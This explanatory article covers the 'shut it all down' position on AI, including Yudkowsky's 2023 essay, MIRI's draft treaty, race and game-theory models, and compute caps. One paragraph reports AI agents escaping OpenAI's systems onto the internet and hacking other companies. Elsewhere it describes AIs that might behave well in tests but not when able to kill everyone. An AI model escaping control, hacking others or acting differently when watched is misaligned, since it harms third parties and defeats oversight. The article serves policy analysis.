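# The "shut it all down" position on AI: compute caps, military enforcement and no exceptions for governments

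## What does "shut it all down" demand, and where did the demand come from?

People who hold the "shut it all down" position on artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems, in every country and with no end date, because they expect an AI much smarter than humans to kill everyone. Such a stop, which governments would lift only when stated conditions hold, is a halt, whereas a pause is limited in length or scope. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for two decades on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely and now warns against building it with present methods. In November 2025, MIRI published a version of his demand as a draft treaty.

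AI companies make a model through a training run, a computation that sets the model's parameters from data. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Nobody writes them by hand, and reading them doesn't reveal why the model behaves as it does. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Training requires AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, and a leading developer links thousands of them into a cluster. The same kind of chip runs the finished model for users, so closing a cluster can stop both training and use.

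A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached. In March 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4, probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty.

### The pause letter and the TIME essay

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider put their number at 1,125 at the time, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 30,000, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

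Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He respected those who had and thought a six-month stop was better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It discussed "human-competitive" AI, while he worried about what happens once AI passes human ability. He also thought six months was far too short. Researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. If that is roughly right, six months is about a sixtieth of the time needed, though the guess rests on little besides the age of the field.

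In place of the letter's request he set out a list:

1. An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs.
2. The closing of all large GPU clusters.
3. A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years as better algorithms made training more efficient.
4. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the forbidden work could not simply move abroad.
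5. Tracking of every GPU sold.
6. No exceptions, including for governments and militaries.
7. Willingness to enforce all this by force, up to an airstrike on a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

Most of these items support the others. A ban on "large" training runs needs a compute threshold, and that threshold has to fall if developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Officials cannot enforce it unless they know where the chips are. An agreement among some countries fails if another country continues the work, which is how Yudkowsky came to support military force. Anyone who accepts the first item but rejects the rest therefore needs to explain how else the moratorium would hold.

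He did consider one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the level where it starts to talk or plan. He would have dropped this exception at once if it complicated matters.

The list makes sense only if superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, would very likely be lethal. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, so engineers could not learn from the first failure and try again,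 as they normally do. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that good behaviour in tests may not carry over, because people can safely test only an AI that sees no realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI that must already be safe does see that option. Yudkowsky did not think survival impossible in principle, but Futurism quotes his view that it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of system from today's.

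### From an essay to a draft treaty

The demand grew out of disappointment with technical work. From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI's main work was research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe (MIRI, 2025, fundraising appeal). On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with that post. The TIME essay followed within a year. By 2024 MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, and one of its aims was to make an agreement among the major governments more likely (see the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*).

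Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the case to a general audience in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its three parts cover the argument, a fictional account of how disaster might happen, and what to do. The book is deliberately blunt. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes MIRI's bet that a public tired of cautious messaging would respond to a plain message. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction of extinction to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This matters for the policy demand because a halt based on that prediction could end if techniques and understanding changed.

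The same month, MIRI rejected a compromise that many people find natural, in which one project under tight international control would do all frontier development and everyone else would be banned from it. MIRI (2025) argued on its blog that the most likely outcome by far would still be that everyone dies, because no developer knows how to do the work safely.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It kept the TIME essay's ceiling on training compute and set it well below the size of GPT-4's training run. Yudkowsky's essay had called for closing the large clusters, but the draft would require owners of any cluster bigger than a well-funded university lab's to move it into a monitored facility,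 where the chips could keep running today's models. Inspectors would close a facility only if they could not verify what its chips were doing. Further training of an existing model would face a tighter limit than a new run, so people could keep using the models they have but could not improve them much.

The draft is also stricter than the essay about research. Yudkowsky dealt with better algorithms by lowering the compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues let officials revise the ceiling too, but they would also ban or closely supervise research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence, make AI chips more efficient or help developers escape inspection. They would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. The treaty's technical body could also authorise special training runs for medical or safety purposes, which makes an ordinary procedure of the exception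 Yudkowsky half-heartedly offered for biology.

MIRI also expects a slower path than the essay, which called for immediate agreements. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could check. Military action remains in the text as a last resort, after sanctions and other measures.

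Scher and colleagues also rest their case for a treaty on a weaker claim about the risk of extinction. They share the view that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. Someone who finds Yudkowsky's certainty absurd could support a treaty for that reason. That person need not accept every means of enforcement, however, since a risk of war that seems worth running to prevent near-certain extinction may not seem worth running to prevent a 10% chance of it.

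Scher and colleagues say the halt should last until developers have found and put in place proper safeguards, which could take decades, or, in another phrasing, as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment. They give no date, and none of the treaty's fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, contains a test for whether those problems are solved. The treaty sets out a procedure instead. Its technical body would test new models in secret and could revise the training thresholds, subject to veto by the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. A fundamental change would need an amendment by consensus of that council, so either government could keep the halt in force against the other's wishes. All parties would meet for a review every three years. A country could also leave on twelve months' notice, but during those months the others could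 act to ensure that it did not keep the means to pursue superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. The end of the halt therefore depends on two rival governments agreeing that a scientific problem is solved, with no agreed standard for a solution. This is a real gap, though perhaps an unavoidable one in a text from 2025, because the science of alignment hardly exists and nobody can yet say how to test a solution.

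*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written for the book's first anniversary, describes how, in the year since the book came out, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. It also describes how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of OpenAI's systems onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents add evidence for the original demand, and they support one step of the argument rather well, that present training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. They give much less support to the last step, from misbehaviour that people detected and survived to the death of everyone.

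In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay from September 2026, Soares calls extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. In an interview the following month, he put the probability of extinction within a decade above 50%. He said governments should halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers should turn to specialised uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). Soares now recommends the specialised AI that Yudkowsky would have given up in 2023 to keep the rule simple.

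### Five positions that people confuse

By the autumn of 2026, politicians, researchers and heads of AI companies were all talking about slowing or stopping AI, but they held at least five different positions.

| Position | What stops | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing; developers improve frontier models more slowly | As long as safety work needs to keep up |
| Timed pause | Training beyond the current frontier | A fixed or roughly fixed period |
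| Ban on superintelligence alone | Work on superintelligence; lesser AI may still advance | Indefinite, or until conditions hold |
| Halt to frontier training | All training of more capable general AI | Until conditions hold |
| Closing the hardware base | The large clusters, and with them much of today's AI use | Until governments let the clusters reopen |

The AI companies' own proposal is pacing, which means slowing the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Pacing delays the next model but doesn't prevent it. For someone who thinks that superintelligence built by present methods kills everyone, pacing helps only if researchers solve the alignment problem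 in the extra time.

The 2023 letter asked for a timed pause. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also proposed one. As Semafor's *View* describes it, the United States and China would stop frontier research together for a couple of years while the industry builds safeguards. The group calls this Plan A, but *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) uses the term for a broader category, a global pause that would ideally last decades and that its supporters might try to make indefinite. A pause of decades is a very different request from a pause of a couple of years, and comes close to a halt.

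The "shut it all down" position demands more than a ban on superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for such a ban, and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to impose one in September 2026. But it is hard to know when the ban would apply. Definitions vary. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while the Persuasion article describes systems that are fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Under any definition, developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Their proposal therefore bans superintelligence in its first article and then forbids training far short of it, aiming to stop before anyone builds an AI that could automate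 AI research and speed up everything after. Someone who wants superintelligence banned but expects better chatbots every year has not agreed to this margin, which supporters of a full halt believe the ban needs in order to work.

A halt to frontier training would leave today's AI services running. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, tells listeners who imagine ChatGPT being switched off that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the current ones. Closing the hardware base would also disrupt current services, because the same clusters train new models and run existing ones.

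Read literally, Yudkowsky's TIME essay calls for closing the hardware base, since it asks for the shutdown of the clusters as well as the training runs. He described the clusters as the places where companies refine the most powerful AIs, which may mean that he had only training in mind, but he made no provision for keeping them open to run existing models. MIRI's draft treaty would halt frontier training and restrict research. Its ceiling lies below the frontier, so it would also rule out many new models weaker than those already in use. It would put the hardware under inspection but leave most of it switched on, so "shut it all down" describes the treaty less well than the essay.

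Governments would impose all of these measures, or companies would agree to them together. A call for one company to stop regardless of what its rivals do is a separate demand. Alexander, who wants a global pause, argues against it.

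## Why do supporters think that no company or country can stop alone?

Supporters of a halt take their demand to governments because they expect a developer that stopped by itself to lose its position and leave the danger where it was. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods endangers everyone, whoever builds it.
2. Each developer expects its rivals to keep going.
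3. A developer that stops alone therefore postpones the danger at best.
4. It also gives up revenue, researchers and influence over how the others behave.
5. So it keeps going, which gives its rivals their own reason to keep going.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues call the result a collective action problem, in which each party does what seems sensible to it and all of them end up in danger. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt describes companies that speed up because their competitors do, and he sees no sign that they can or will stop themselves. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues in *Persuasion* that solving alignment would not be enough either, because even if one scientist found the answer, another company or country could still rush ahead without it.

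Step 4 is the weakest, because influence is worth keeping only if the developer uses it to reduce the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who agrees with him may want a company to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The first three steps don't depend on how well the company behaves, because its rivals would still be there if it stopped.

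Opponents of a halt also rely on step 2. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month. Supporters conclude from the same premise that the US and China must stop together. Both arguments therefore depend heavily on how quickly rivals would catch up and whether they would carry on.

### How long would a lone stop last?

None of the leading American AI companies has much of a lead over the others. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new top model between 18 November and 11 December 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. The three models scored 154, 150 and 152 respectively, with overlapping margins of error. If any one of these companies had stopped that winter, its rivals would already have had a model about as good.

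Countries are further apart than companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and superintelligence is an unknown distance beyond that.

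Later measurements support the six-month figure. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds about the same gap on hacking tasks alone, where the best model with publicly downloadable parameters is the Chinese GLM-5.3. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate of up to nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

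Other reports describe a much closer contest. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, a Chinese model scored 81.1 on a set of tests in the autumn of 2026, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) says that China leads on some indicators. But a gap in test scores doesn't convert simply into time. When the best models all score above 80, a difference of two points may represent months of progress. Even estimates in months depend on the method. Because companies release models at intervals, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a line drawn through all the American models. Estimates of six months and nine months may therefore be consistent with each other.

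All these figures measure the gap between two groups that are both advancing, and Chinese developers advance faster partly because they can follow the Americans. They use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and they adopt methods that American companies have already paid to test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead, but distillation closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow.

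If that is right, an American stop would delay superintelligence by more than MIRI's figure of six months. Chinese companies could copy existing American models until they caught up, but after that they would have to advance on their own. Each later capability, including superintelligence, might then arrive about a year later than if the Americans had continued, assuming that American researchers and spare chips did not move to China. Even a year is very little time for people who think the work on alignment could take decades.

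The estimate of a "couple of years" for a joint pause has less evidence to support it. In Epoch AI's data, the French model Mistral Medium 3 scored about the same in May 2025 as an American model from the previous October. This is only one score with a wide margin of error, and Mistral could learn from American models too, but it suggests that the next developer in line might catch up sooner than Scher and colleagues assume.

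### How competition makes developers careless

A short lead is dangerous as well as easy to lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

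Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity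 between them. They take more when *μ* is larger, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

Knowledge makes matters worse. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to the first row, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Published test scores have probably moved today's companies towards the last row, and their leads were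 short in late 2025.

Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should build trust, merge and agree to take more care than competition would allow. Supporters of a halt can accept that competition makes teams less careful, but not the whole model, because in it every team builds AI and any team that chooses complete safety is certain to succeed. MIRI denies that any team could choose complete safety today, so it rejects the single joint project that would follow from the model.

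### When would a mutual halt hold?

A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, can include the choice to stop. Suppose two powers each decide whether to race or halt. A controlled lead in superintelligence is worth 100 to the power that gets it, and living under a rival's lead is worth 20. A mutual halt is worth 60 to each, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Any race, even by one power alone, ends in catastrophe with probability *r*.

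Racing alone is then worth 100(1 − *r*), and being left behind is worth 20(1 − *r*). If both race, each has an even chance of taking the lead, so the expected value for each is 60(1 − *r*).

| Risk *r* | Race alone | Both halt | Both race | Halt alone | Confidence in the rival's halt needed before halting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 18 | Halting never pays |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
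| 0.9 | 10 | 60 | 6 | 2 | 7% |

If its rival races, a power does better by racing than by halting, at any risk short of certainty. If its rival halts, racing is better only if 100(1 − *r*) exceeds 60, which means that *r* is below 0.4. Below that level, each power races whatever the other does, and both end up with less than the 60 each would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt achieves nothing unless something stops the parties from breaking it.

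When the risk *r* is above 0.4, neither power wants to race if the other has halted, so a mutual halt is stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a power that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. The outcome therefore depends on what each power expects the other to do. Halting is the better choice for a power that believes its rival will halt with a probability above 2(1 − *r*)/(3*r*), a threshold that falls quickly as the risk grows.

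When *r* is close to 1, nobody gains by racing, because everyone will very likely die whoever wins. Yudkowsky believes that this is the real situation, which is why his TIME essay asked governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests and called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. Miotti makes the same point more politely when he writes that no country has an interest in any actor, itself included, building such a system.

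Scher and colleagues offer a weaker premise, a 10% chance of extinction. At that risk (*r* = 0.1), a halt raises each power's payoff only slightly, from 54 to 60, but either could get 90 by cheating. A government that accepts the treaty only because of a 10% risk therefore has a strong motive to break it, so the treaty needs dependable verification and penalties. If both governments shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty, a halt would need much less policing.

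Governments may disagree about the risk. One that puts *r* at 0.1 will race even if its rival puts it at 0.9, and the rival, expecting this, will race too. This helps explain much of MIRI's effort to persuade governments, since convincing only one of them is not enough.

The illustration also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because a power with no competitor could take more care. With these payoffs, halting alone is the better choice if it more than triples the chance of avoiding catastrophe, for example from 10% to over 30%. People who think careful engineering could make superintelligence safe should take this possibility seriously, though MIRI does not.

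### Developers who say they would stop if others did

Some AI company leaders say they would rather not be racing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. He added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as human-level AI drew near, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

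Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* takes such remarks as a sign that the executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player keeps racing even after everyone else has stopped. Strictly speaking, Hassabis described the other situation, the one above 0.4, in which a player would stop if the others did. Such a player needs only assurance that they will, which a treaty could provide.

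Amodei's condition was different: he wanted the United States to stop selling AI chips to China. In a Davos session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he and Hassabis both said they would prefer a slower pace. When the moderator suggested that Amodei could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Ending the chip sales would leave only the competition between him and Hassabis, which he was confident they could work out. His plan would hold China back without its consent, whereas MIRI wants China as a founding party to the halt.

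By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios describes him as one of many insiders who want someone else to impose restraint on the whole field. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to slow down, according to El Financiero.

A company that offers to stop if others do is not bound by the offer until they accept. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, and Axios also reports these efforts. A company can object to state rules and still want national or international ones. Even so, its support for limits that would bind it and its rivals now is better evidence of its willingness to stop than its answer to a hypothetical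 question on a stage.

### Is China racing, and could the leader slow down?

Some of the Chinese government's conduct suggests that it has priorities other than reaching superintelligence first, although Bessent spoke as if China would certainly carry on. Chinese companies follow close behind American ones, but that doesn't show that their government is trying to get there first. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry. A government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive within a few years would probably have taken the chips, although it might also think that it can't win without making its own.

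The case for a worldwide halt doesn't depend on whether China is determined to build advanced AI first. If American companies stopped alone, a Chinese company that wanted only to sell better chatbots would still overtake them. China's intentions matter more to the case for racing. If Beijing has no fixed aim of getting there first, it may be open to an offer to stop together, and Washington can't find out by assuming that it would refuse.

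Talk of a race can also help produce one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei had written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and should make that lead as large as possible. Qian argues that without an agreed target, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to slowing down. Qian also thinks much of the fear about China rests on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

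In the illustration, this kind of talk does the most harm when *r* is above 0.4, because continuing is then worthwhile only for a side that believes its rival will continue. Supporters of a halt run the same risk whenever they insist that nobody will stop alone. They need to convince governments that stopping alone would fail without also convincing them that the other side would never agree to stop together.

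Some people who cite the AI race don't act as if it were that close. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he nevertheless pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the sales also give them computing power they are short of.

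ChinaTalk makes the best case that the leader could slow down by itself. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a leader that gave up a large share of its computing power would lose less of its lead than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage (four doublings) gives American developers a 13-month lead, giving up half their computing power would shorten that lead by about three months. If they instead waited longer to release finished models, the lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy.

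These calculations are rough and depend heavily on one estimate of how much distillation helps. The lead may be larger than it looks, since American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this. Anthropic also says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

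All of this supports pacing, which uses up part of a lead, but an indefinite halt uses up any lead. Even a 14-month lead, the widest gap Epoch AI found, would run out early in a halt meant to last until researchers solved alignment.

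## How would a cap on training compute work, and why would it have to fall?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train one AI model. Supporters of a halt use it as a proxy for dangerous capability, which they would like to forbid. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can calculate in advance how much computation the training will take.

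Progress in AI comes from compute, better algorithms and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Algorithms and data are information, so people can copy and hide them easily. Compute comes from thousands of expensive chips, which are much harder to hide. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030.

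A numerical limit also leaves governments less to argue about than a word like "large". Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The parallel is imperfect because kilotons measure destructive force directly, while FLOP measure only one of the things that make a model capable. Much of the criticism of compute caps is based on that difference.

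### How to count a training run

One way to count starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, then

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

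A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training compute is harder to count for a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues use. Counting all the parameters would give an estimate 18 times too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions this design as one reason regulators need to decide which compute counts.

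The other way starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 50% is good. The draft measures speed in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by changing the number format.

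Outsiders often lack the figures for either method. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the estimate's 90% confidence interval spans roughly a factor of five, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Estimates would be much less uncertain if developers had to declare their model size, data and chips to officials.

### The limits in the draft treaty

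Scher and colleagues propose four main limits, which they describe as best guesses:

| Limit | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model |
| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| 10²² FLOP | Above this, a developer needs approval and officials monitor the run |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Nobody may keep a larger cluster outside a monitored facility |

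The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the frontier, as these approximate figures show:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1/500 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1/3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

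Of these models, only GPT-2 would need no approval. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't stop them from training such models.

Scher and colleagues don't know what scale is dangerous, and they also want a margin in case algorithms improve. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet the new limits. Their proposal is gentler in one respect, since nobody would have to delete a model that exceeds the ceiling.

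The cluster limit is meant to make a secret violation slow. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. They would reach the limits after these times:

- 10²² FLOP: about 15 days
- 10²³ FLOP: about five months
- 10²⁴ FLOP: about four years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, so their figures for the first and last of these are one week and two years. Under either assumption, a hobbyist is unlikely to pass the monitoring limit by accident, and someone trying to break the ceiling with undeclared chips would need years.

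The ban on further training is easier to break. Anyone can download the parameters of many strong models, and someone with 16 undeclared chips could use 10²³ FLOP to improve one within five months, or in half that time with 8-bit numbers. Ten such clusters could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five months, if their owners found a way to train one model across separate sites. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such methods, and they consider lowering the cluster limit to eight chips. A lower limit would slow cheating, but small clusters are already much harder to locate than large ones.

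### Why a fixed ceiling would fail

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a ceiling that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and is meant to hold capability constant has to follow

ceiling after *t* years = 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ

With *g* = 3, the value Scher and colleagues use, the ceiling would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and about 4 × 10²¹ after five. The five-year ceiling is below the level at which monitoring starts under the draft, so officials would by then have to forbid runs that they would not have monitored in the first year.

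The same calculation applies to the limit on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 two years later. The draft allows 16 chips outside monitored facilities. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to five chips after a year and to one after two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 is three to ten times as fast as most consumer hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers one to two years later. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computer and think it would be wrong to try.

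Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. More people can therefore afford to train a dangerous model, even if the number of FLOP it needs stays the same. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the same computing power would cost about $135,000 five years later.

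If governments left the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP instead, legal models would keep improving. With efficiency tripling each year (*g* = 3), a run at the ceiling would achieve after five years what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and it would match a run the size of Grok 4's after a little under six. A fixed ceiling would still slow progress a great deal. Compute now grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Under a fixed ceiling it would grow threefold, which is still far too fast for a halt meant to last decades.

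### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that covers models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error *L* from its size *N* and its training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

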